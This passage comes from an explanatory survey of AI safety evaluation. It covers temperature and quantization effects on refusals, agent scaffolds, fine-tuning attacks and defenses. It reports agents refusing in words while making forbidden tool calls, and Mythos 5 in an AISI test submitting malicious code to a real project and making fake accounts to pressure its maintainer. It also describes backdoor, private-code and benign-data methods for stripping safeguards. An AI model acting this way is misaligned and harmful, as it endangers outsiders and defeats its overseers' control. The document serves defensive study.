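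Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the share of prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B's label changed across five seeds from 5.1% to 23.6%. Even with greedy decoding, which should in theory give the same answer every time, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because graphics processors can round sums differently from run to run. Some label changes also came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't necessarily make a test repeatable.

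Larsen also examined, for Llama 3.1 8B only, how many answers a tester needs per prompt. With answers from all temperatures pooled, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority label of three answers matched it for 95.1%. At a fixed temperature, a single answer matched the majority label of the five seeds for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

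The majority label is useful for estimating how a model usually behaves, but it is the wrong measure for a worst-case audit, which must catch rare harmful answers. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 20 tries on average counts as a refusal by majority, and three samples would miss the harmful answer 86% of the time. A tester would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

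Prasad and Pal (2026) tested temperature and compression together in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They ran nine models at three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. They completed 161 of the 162 possible combinations, which produced about 322,000 answers for a panel of six models to judge.

Compressing the models to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards initially and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature often changed the average success rate only modestly, but the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1 for vulnerable models. The two settings didn't systematically make each other worse. An index comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate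 effects ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, where a negative score means the combination was less harmful than the sum.

The average attack success rate and the instability of individual outcomes measure different things, so one can change without the other. In an invented set of 100 harmful prompts, a model at temperature 0 always complies with 10 and always refuses the other 90, so its attack success rate is 10% and repeating a prompt never changes the outcome. At temperature 1, it complies with the original 10 only 60% of the time, but with 40 of the others 10% of the time. The attack success rate is still 10%, because (10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.10. But half the prompts now have unstable outcomes, and a user who tries each prompt 20 times can expect at least one harmful answer to about 45 of them, up from 10.

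Larsen's data show a mild version of this. The rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, where flips were most common, though he suspects that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as compliance. Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit compression usually leaves average safety unchanged, but that doesn't show how many prompts can yield a harmful answer.

Experiments like these are much harder to run on the strongest commercial models, because outsiders can't compress the weights and developers have begun to remove the temperature setting.

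### Compressed copies of the same model

Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found far more damage from 4-bit compression than Prasad and Pal did. He compared six open-weight models, none larger than about 7 billion weights, with their compressed copies. Eleven of the copies used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of rounding weights to 4 bits. In seven of those 11, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B had the 68-point drop but gained 8 points on the quality measure, so an operator who checked only quality would have approved it. Copies in Q4_K_M, a format popular for running models on personal computers, changed by less than 3 points.

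Two studies that both tested AWQ at 4 bits came to nearly opposite conclusions. Ege Kaya offers a likely reason in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*. Rounding adds a small error to every weight, and if the exact pattern of errors matters, two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Audits would disagree only because they tested different models if the size of the errors were all that mattered.

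To test whether the pattern of rounding errors mattered, Kaya built full-precision models with artificial errors as large as the real rounding error. The real 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, against 45.0% for the original, a drop of 10.3 points. Six versions with shuffled or random errors averaged a drop of only 1.1 points, with individual results in both directions. Reversing the sign of every error raised compliance by an estimated 3.7 points, though that estimate alone isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Halving every error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding.

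"4-bit" covers several configurations, and a test of one 4-bit copy doesn't carry over to another. Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B stayed within about a percentage point of the original on the jailbreak prompts, while Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same model refused 23 percentage points less often than the original. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. Even 8-bit copies, which showed no reliable change in their overall compliance rate, gave responses that were labeled differently from the original's on 3% to 10% of prompts.

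One of Kaya's results also depended on a prefill. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content for 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was larger, at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Without a prefill, the copy showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. The two tests used different prompts, and prefilling "Sure, here is" on the jailbreak prompts didn't reproduce the increase, so the effect may require both a particular opening and a particular kind of request. Prasad and Pal found little compounding between compression and temperature, but the same can't be assumed for compression and prefill.

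Measuring only refusal rates can miss changes in other behavior. In one comparison in *Jagged Robustness* (2026), an AWQ copy fulfilled unsafe requests 3.7 percentage points less often than the original but was deceptive 2.7 points more often. Another 4-bit copy fulfilled unsafe requests 4.3 points more often and was deceptive 11.0 points more often.

Operators can also compress the *key-value cache*, which stores a model's intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, describe this as a default in production software. They tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, a wider range than most of this research covers, and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%.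 Compressing the cache leaves the weights unchanged, so an auditor would not detect it by confirming that an operator is running the approved weights file.

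## What changes when the model is given tools and a scaffold?

A language model only writes text, so it needs other software to send an email or delete a file. A business gives the model a tool by describing it in the model's context, including the tool's name, purpose and required inputs. To use the tool, the model writes a short structured request. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A model running in this loop is called an *agent*, and it can take hundreds of steps between one human message and the next.

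Scaffolds often carry out a model's tool calls before anyone has read them, whereas a harmful answer in a chat usually does damage only if a person acts on it. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests will occasionally write a harmful answer in a chat. If the same model has a shell, a program that runs typed commands, it could erase a server, and with an administrator's credentials it could erase all of the company's servers. The refusal rate is 99% in all three cases, so it leaves out most of what determines the risk.

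Tools also make W(C), the audit's worst case, harder to measure. A command that deletes a folder is harmless in a tutorial but harmful when an agent runs it on a customer's only copy, so the judge needs information about what the tools can reach. The input x also grows, because every web page or email that a tool returns is added to the context. People with no account can therefore write part of the input, and some hide instructions there for the agent to follow, an attack called *prompt injection*.

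### Delegation and the missing answer options

A scaffold might weaken safeguards even without dangerous tools, because it can rewrite a request before the model receives it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of six models with 62,808 evaluations. The study compared asking the models questions directly with using three scaffolds. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning between steps, and the multi-agent scaffold has critic agents review its work. Map-reduce splits a task into parts, gives each part to a separate worker call and combines the results. The study measured four safety properties: social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal of harmless requests.

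ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.7 percentage points and the multi-agent scaffold lowered it by 0.6, both within the 2-point margin Gringras chose beforehand. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra failure for every 14 questions.

Much of that loss came from the way the test worked. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras traced 1,285 worker calls and found the options in at most 4% of them. The workers were therefore answering open questions, but most of the scoring still required a letter. When he passed the options to the workers, 40% to 89% of the loss disappeared. The scaffold had almost no effect in comparisons that used the same answer format with and without it.

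Changing only a question's format can change a safety score by more than any of the scaffolds did. Five models gave safe answers to 83.0% of the bias questions in multiple-choice form and to 99.2% of the same questions without options. On sycophancy questions, the share of safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2% when Gringras removed the options, so more lenient grading of open answers is unlikely to explain the safety gains. Removing the options made the models look safer on bias, so it can't by itself explain why map-reduce made them look less safe. A more likely reason is that the map-reduce workers never saw the options and sent back material that was little help in choosing among them.

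The other 11% to 60% of the loss seems to be real. If those shares apply to the average, map-reduce reduced actual safety by between 0.8 and 4.4 points. Gringras attributes this part of the loss to the wording of the scaffold's prompts. When he told models to check their answers for bias, they abandoned correct answers, and scores on the bias test fell by 2.3 points for Claude Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

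The averages also hide large differences between models. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Scaffolds, like system prompts, therefore need to be tested again with each model. Gringras built his software with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, but his conclusions held when he left it out. The more important limit is that he scored answers to questions, which don't show whether an agent would misuse a tool.

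### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Safety training mostly rewards a model for refusing in text and may not have the same effect on tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested this with six models in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Each agent had four or five simulated tools that returned sensitive data with planted personal details. In each field, five scenarios used a known jailbreak technique to ask for forbidden data, and two asked for it directly.

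Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral one told the model to use its tools to help the user. Another also told it to check that each request was authorized and to explain any refusal. The last told the model to call tools proactively. Fixed rules, not another language model, determined whether a call was forbidden. Each percentage in the table is based on about 756 interactions with one model under one prompt.

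| Model | Made a forbidden call: neutral / safety / tool-encouraging | Refused in words but made the call: neutral / safety / tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 / 5 / 26 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 / 27 / 84 | 21 / 7 / 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 / 43 / 76 | 4 / 5 / 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 / 62 / 50 | 4 / 7 / 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 / 36 / 75 | 8 / 6 / 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 / 40 / 85 | 7 / 4 / 8 |

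A low rate in the right-hand column can be misleading, because a model that never refuses can't contradict itself. DeepSeek's rate is 1% under the tool-encouraging prompt, even though it made forbidden calls in half of all interactions. The share of verbal refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, that share is 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals) and 7.2% for Claude. A tester who read only the final messages would have counted the interactions with both a refusal and a forbidden call as safe.

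Under the safety prompt, 219 contradictions remained, and every model produced some. Nearly half came from the legal scenarios, where mentions of privilege and confidentiality reliably triggered refusals in text but often didn't stop the tool calls. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message to the user but put the real Social Security number in the tool call, where a filter that read only the message would have missed it.

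The scoring behind these rates used only the last message, so some models may have fetched the data, recognized the problem and then refused. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so. A model that then apologized and said it couldn't help would count as contradicting itself, even though the call had failed. The published rates include those runs, so they may overstate how often a model refuses while the data gets out. But the keyword test for refusals missed some that a language model recognized, which lowers the rates.

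Claude also leads partly because it uses tools less. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In interactions with at least one call, all six models made a forbidden one 76% to 89% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, since in most of the fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. But Claude's figure could still get much worse in a product that requires a tool call at every turn.

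Blocking software limited the damage, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often with it as without it, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points. Under the neutral prompt, the software cut the share of interactions that exposed personal details by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. In one of these runs, Claude identified a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security, but then concluded that the tools had their own access controls and requested four production passwords and keys. The software blocked these calls, which would have gone through in an identical deployment without it.

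### Steps, budgets and combinations of tools

Cartagena and Teixeira capped each interaction at ten turns, and most were much shorter. The whole experiment, with more than 17,000 runs, cost about $120 in fees. Tests of long tasks cost far more per run, but short tests can miss a great deal. If steps are independent, a hypothetical agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful action at each step has a 1% chance of at least one over 10 steps and a 39% chance over 500. Steps usually aren't independent, though. An agent that has already failed by every permitted route may be more inclined to try a forbidden one, so the risk late in a long task can't be inferred from the risk in the first few steps.

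More steps and a larger compute budget also let an agent complete harmful tasks it would otherwise have failed. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. It then finishes the whole task in 13% of attempts. If the scaffold detects every error and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the same model finishes in 90% of attempts. Real scaffolds miss some errors, and some mistakes can't be undone, so the gain in practice depends on the task. A test showing that a model can't carry out some attack therefore applies only to the scaffold and budget that were tested.

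Long tasks add another setting that nobody chooses directly, a summary of the agent's earlier work. When the record of that work outgrows the context, the scaffold replaces it with a summary written by a model, a step called *compaction*. The agent then relies on the summary for what it has tried and what it is allowed to do, so it can act on a mistake in an early summary for the rest of the run.

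Each additional tool doubles the number of possible tool sets. The example of 9,600 configurations allowed for five tool sets, but five tools that a customer can each switch on or off make 32, which would bring the total to 61,440. There are also almost 10 million possible sequences of ten calls to five tools, even ignoring what each call contains. Testing the tools one at a time isn't enough, because a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable until an agent uses them together. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work in which individually harmless calls combined into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90%. Software that checks each call separately, as theirs does, can miss such a sequence.

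### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation that combined most of these conditions. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

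In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut down all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behavior severe.

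The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because the nine affected runs were not independent, dividing 9 by 43 gives only a rough idea of how often the behavior would recur.

Several features of the configuration contributed to the agents' misbehavior. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, without which the agents couldn't have reached anyone outside. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers for cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system was monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward such methods, but it notes that agents also misbehaved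 in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Customers can grant internet access and set hard tasks, but AISI could disable the classifiers only because it is a trusted tester. Its configuration space was therefore larger than a customer's. The incident gives a lower bound for that larger space, but it doesn't show that an ordinary customer could have caused the same incident.

The model mattered as well as the settings. In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run from just before the attack, with simulated tools. They edited the compaction summary to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the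 task without being questioned, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits.

They then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A clear instruction evidently prevents many more attacks than evidence about the target does, but it isn't a reliable safeguard by itself. The instruction might have worked better in the system prompt, where businesses normally put such limits. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is more worrying for an auditor, because Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about what is in scope.

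To measure how common the behavior is, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. All the models ran with their cyber classifiers off, so the experiment doesn't show how many attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

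Two models can have the same low score for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they didn't attack. In one such run, Mythos 5 couldn't get an email account or pass GitHub's test for blocking automated sign-ups. A business that gives its agent a working email account removes one of those obstacles, so GPT-5.5's score of zero may not carry over to that configuration. Opus 4.8 often ran out of context, so its attack rate might have been higher in longer runs.

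The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that they were being tested.

### Taking the internet away

Evaluators can also be wrong about which configuration they are testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside company. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases because it didn't include a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

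Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one at AISI to a failure of operational security, the models' biased reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in the company's own everyday use. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI still allows internet access in its tests, but staff must now justify it each time.

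These are sensible precautions, since testing a dangerous configuration can cause the harm the test is meant to measure. But Anthropic's customers still run agents on the live web, a configuration that its internal evaluations no longer include. Simulated websites can partly replace live ones if the model treats them as real. In AISI's simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra described the tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs. Its 32% attack rate could therefore be higher or lower than its rate on the real internet.

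## Can a fine-tuning service be kept from removing safeguards?

A fine-tuning service can catch many attempts to remove a model's safeguards and often repair the damage, but nobody has shown how to do this for every dataset a customer might upload. Each fine-tuning job produces a new model, so the tests of the original don't apply to it.

### What the customer supplies and what the provider can inspect

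In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts with examples of correct responses, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes as often written by people. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a different method, in which the customer defines a grader that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training moves it toward the ones that score higher. To know what this training rewards, a provider therefore has to examine the grader as well as the prompts.

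*Antibody* (2026) assumes that the provider has full control over the training, and *Surgery* (2026) describes the provider keeping the finished model on its own servers. Under these conditions, the provider can inspect the data before training, test the model afterwards, and filter its inputs and outputs when it is in use.

On Microsoft's Azure service, a fine-tuning job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Filters then check prompts and answers, although Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes all of the default policies as configurable.

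The provider can't observe the customer's intentions, and an honest customer may upload harmful data by accident. Good performance on the customer's task doesn't show that the model is still safe. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants the model to keep doing its stated task well, because good performance hides the loss of safety.

### From ten harmful examples to none

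In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through the public API for under $0.20. According to a 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), the resulting models complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech.

Providers now screen uploaded training data, and later attacks avoid openly harmful examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) reproduced eight published attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, and all eight got past the existing checks. Some teach the model a pattern of obedience that carries over to harmful requests. Others teach it a private code, hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, or install a *backdoor*, which is harmful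 behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

An attack can work even without harmful training examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, overtrained two small models on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B. The test used only 50 requests, and refusals were identified by keywords, so some answers not counted as refusals may still have been useless to an attacker.

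### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened safety somewhat. Later measurements of this effect vary widely. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on math problems, 18.5% after database queries and 30.9% after conversation summaries. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 5,000 general instructions, the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 82% to 95%.

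*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism for the harmful cases. Safety-trained models refuse some harmless requests because the wording resembles that of harmful ones. If a customer's dataset pairs one of these harmless requests with a helpful answer, training pushes the model from refusing to complying. Openly harmful data pushes it the same way, but on different requests. The model may learn to answer only those particular harmless requests, or to refuse less in general.

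In the experiments, the change spread to harmful requests only when the model initially refused many of the training requests and the data contained no *shortcut*, a superficial feature that identifies the affected requests. When there is a shortcut, the model can learn to ignore that feature and keep its other refusals.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests that it tended to refuse. When the model initially refused 94% of these requests and a shortcut was available, it complied with 5% of harmful requests after training. With no shortcut and an initial refusal rate of 91%, it complied with 69%. Removing the shortcut had little effect when the model initially refused only 33% of the training requests. In that case, it complied with 11% of harmful ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are meaningful.

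They then built a dataset of 1,000 examples that met both conditions. Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content, flagged none of them. The table gives average harm scores for responses to a standard set of harmful requests, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Model | After ordinary harmless data | After harmless data that the model tended to refuse | After openly harmful data |
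|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The special dataset did much more damage than ordinary harmless data, which barely changed the scores, but much less than openly harmful data. The damage also grew with the initial refusal rate. Across four sets of 100 examples with identical answers, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as that rate rose from 6% to 88%. The model still refused harmless requests about as often as before (3.5% after training, 3.0% before), so it had not become more compliant generally.

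A comparison of the weight changes supports the mechanism only weakly. Wang and colleagues selected the weights where the changes from the special data and ordinary data differed most. They then measured how closely each set of changes matched those from harmful fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With one harmful dataset, the special data scored 0.13 and ordinary data scored 0.04, but with another the scores were much closer, at 0.23 and 0.20.

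The mechanism also probably doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' results, since a model is unlikely to refuse a request for a database query or a summary. So harmless data may weaken refusal in more than one way.

A provider could look for this kind of data by running the original model on the customer's prompts and counting how often it refuses when the customer's answer complies. But a customer who wants to fix a model that refuses too much would upload the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues also cannot measure in advance whether a given dataset offers a shortcut.

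### Screening the data

Content filters are the simplest defense, but they block some legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer building a classifier complained that Microsoft's screening had stopped a fine-tuning job because of 70 violent examples that the classifier needed. The customer's organization already had permission to change the filters on deployed models.

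Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that filters can't reliably prevent misuse by judging each training example or each later exchange by itself, because every item in an attack can be harmless on its own.

Screening can instead estimate what each example would do to the model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, start from the way training works. A training step on example x changes the weights by about −η g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the training loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is a small step size. If S measures the model's safety, the step changes S by about −η g(x) · ∇S. Each example therefore gets this score:

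harm(x) = g(x) · ∇S

A positive score means training on the example would make the model less safe. Hu and colleagues calculate S from the model's answer to one harmful test request. It is the logit of a word that typically opens a refusal minus the logit of a word that typically opens a compliant answer.

GradShield first fine-tunes on the whole dataset and tests the resulting model. If the model passes, the customer gets it. If it fails, GradShield scores every example, removes those above a cutoff estimated from the spread of the scores, and trains again from the original model. It adjusts the cutoff if the new model is still unsafe or performs its task poorly, and it rejects the job if no cutoff works within a set number of rounds.

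Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless conversation summaries mixed with 100 bad examples. The bad examples were either openly harmful or taught obedience without harmful content. The table shows the attack success rate after training.

| Defense | 100 openly harmful examples | 100 obedience examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 29% |
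| Llama Guard | 7% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

Performance on the summaries hardly changed. GradShield wasn't the best defense in every test, though. On a milder set of toxic conversations, it reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 6%, while adding safety examples to the training data reduced it to 0%.

Heavily contaminated data is harder to clean. When half of 1,000 examples were harmful, one round of filtering left an attack success rate of 26%, and a second round cut it to 1%. When 90% were harmful, two rounds still left 25%. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training, so it adds roughly 25% to the time for a four-pass job, and each further round means training the model again. If a dataset passes the first test, the test is the only added time.

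That saving depends on the safety test being reliable. Hu and colleagues assume it is and explicitly exclude backdoors and private codes. A model with a backdoor would pass the test as long as nobody used the trigger, and GradShield would release it without scoring any examples.

### Constraining the training

A provider can also accept the data and limit what the model learns from it. One such method, Lisa, alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data. Li and colleagues tested it with 2,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. Lisa reduced the share of harmful answers from 89.0% to 78.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 90.0% to 77.5% for Qwen3-4B.

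Li and colleagues also tested SaLoRA, which keeps weight changes away from the directions that matter most for safety. With SaLoRA, both Llama and Qwen refused 99% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA reduced the attack success rate only from 96% to 84% on Llama and from 94% to 88% on Qwen. These methods may prevent accidental damage, but they do little to prevent a deliberate attack. The team tested only small models and found less benefit from Lisa than its developers had reported.

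Stronger constraints take more computing time. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B, training on harmless database examples raised the attack success rate from 0% to 15.4%. A method called STAR-DSS prevented the entire increase but needed 2.45 extra hours on a graphics processor. Another method, Lisa, needed 0.20 hours and left the rate at 12.0%.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Zhang and colleagues propose a repair that needs much less training. They fine-tune the customer's finished model on a single example, repeated ten times, in which the assistant refuses a general request for help getting around security. The table shows attack success rates for three models that they had first fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples.

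| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up slightly safer than they began. When the fine-tuning data also included a useful task, the models kept nearly all of what they had learned. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, which required at least ten examples. Harmless database training had raised that model's attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair returned it to 0%. This was a much easier case than repairing models trained on the harmful datasets.

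A single example is enough, probably because different refusals push the weights in similar directions. When Zhang and colleagues broke down the gradient from one refusal, the 20 strongest directions accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size, depending on the model. Those directions were nearly opposite to the ones in which harmful training had pushed the weights. The choice of example still matters. On Llama-2-7B, a refusal about malware left an attack success rate of 16.4%, whereas the best general refusals left 0%.

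Refusal is as easy to restore as it was to remove, but the speed of this repair helps the provider only because the provider trains the model last. A person with their own copy of the weights can skip the repair.

Backdoors are the hardest case to judge. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers 92.7% of the time before the repair and never after it. Li and colleagues got less consistent results when they retrained backdoored models on 50 refusals. The trigger's success rate fell from 56% to 6% on the safety-trained Qwen3-4B but rose from 82% to 88% on the safety-trained Llama-3.2-3B. The two teams used different triggers, models and repair data, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do mean that a provider can't assume a repair has worked on a trigger it doesn't know about.

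Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that paired the exact question used in their repair with a harmful answer, and the repair still worked. They leave attacks that adapt more fully to the method for future research.

### Testing the finished model

A provider's own tests can change without the customer knowing. An OpenAI customer reported in the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests even though an earlier model with the same data and settings had passed.

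Missed attacks are a more serious problem. According to *CANARY* (2026), when only 1% to 5% of the training examples are bad, the harm may not show up in ordinary answers. The paper's method instead looks for signs of harm in the network's internal activations, which a provider can read because it holds the weights.

Egler and colleagues' auditing agent instead tries to work out how an attacker would use the model. It is also a partial reply to Davies and colleagues, because it considers the whole dataset and the finished model together. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read individual training examples and summaries of the full dataset. It can also question the original and fine-tuned models side by side, run code, and put 330 harmful requests to either model in whatever form the training data suggests. If the model was trained to use a private code, the agent can learn the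 code from the examples, use it to make a harmful request, and decode the answer. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The team ran 20 audits on each of 13 models, eight of them malicious and five harmless. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it caught every attack at least once. Reading the data was essential, since an agent that could only question the two models detected 1.4% of the malicious cases.

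The false-alarm rate is the less certain number because it is based on one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. The true rate could easily be several times higher. When Egler and colleagues set the threshold high enough to eliminate false alarms, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%. A version without code or dataset summaries still detected 45.3%, so more tools don't always help. A lead agent that reviewed ten separate audits and did its own checks detected 49.4% with no false alarms, using only the data and questions to the models.

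Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden on a large service. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The agent would flag about 56 of them along with 999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 19 would point to a malicious job. Some of the other alarms would still be useful, because harmless training can damage safety too. In the study, the agent sometimes gave a high score to a model that had been trained on a little-used language and occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests.

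The agent was worst at detecting *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up bad behavior from number sequences that a misaligned model wrote. It also had trouble with a code hidden in poetry. The eight attacks don't include the one Davies and colleagues built, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would catch it. An attacker might also plant text in the dataset to mislead the agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

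Cost is a smaller obstacle. A basic audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a provider could afford to audit every job and repeat the audit when a result is unclear. Audits with more tools cost more.

### What a provider can claim about every customer model

A provider can make a limited statistical claim about one finished model. If the model gives no harmful answers to 330 requests drawn at random from a population of harmful requests, the provider can say with 95% confidence that it would answer fewer than 1% of the requests in that population harmfully. The claim holds only for the configuration and judge used in the test, and it doesn't cover requests written in a private code or requests that contain an unknown trigger.

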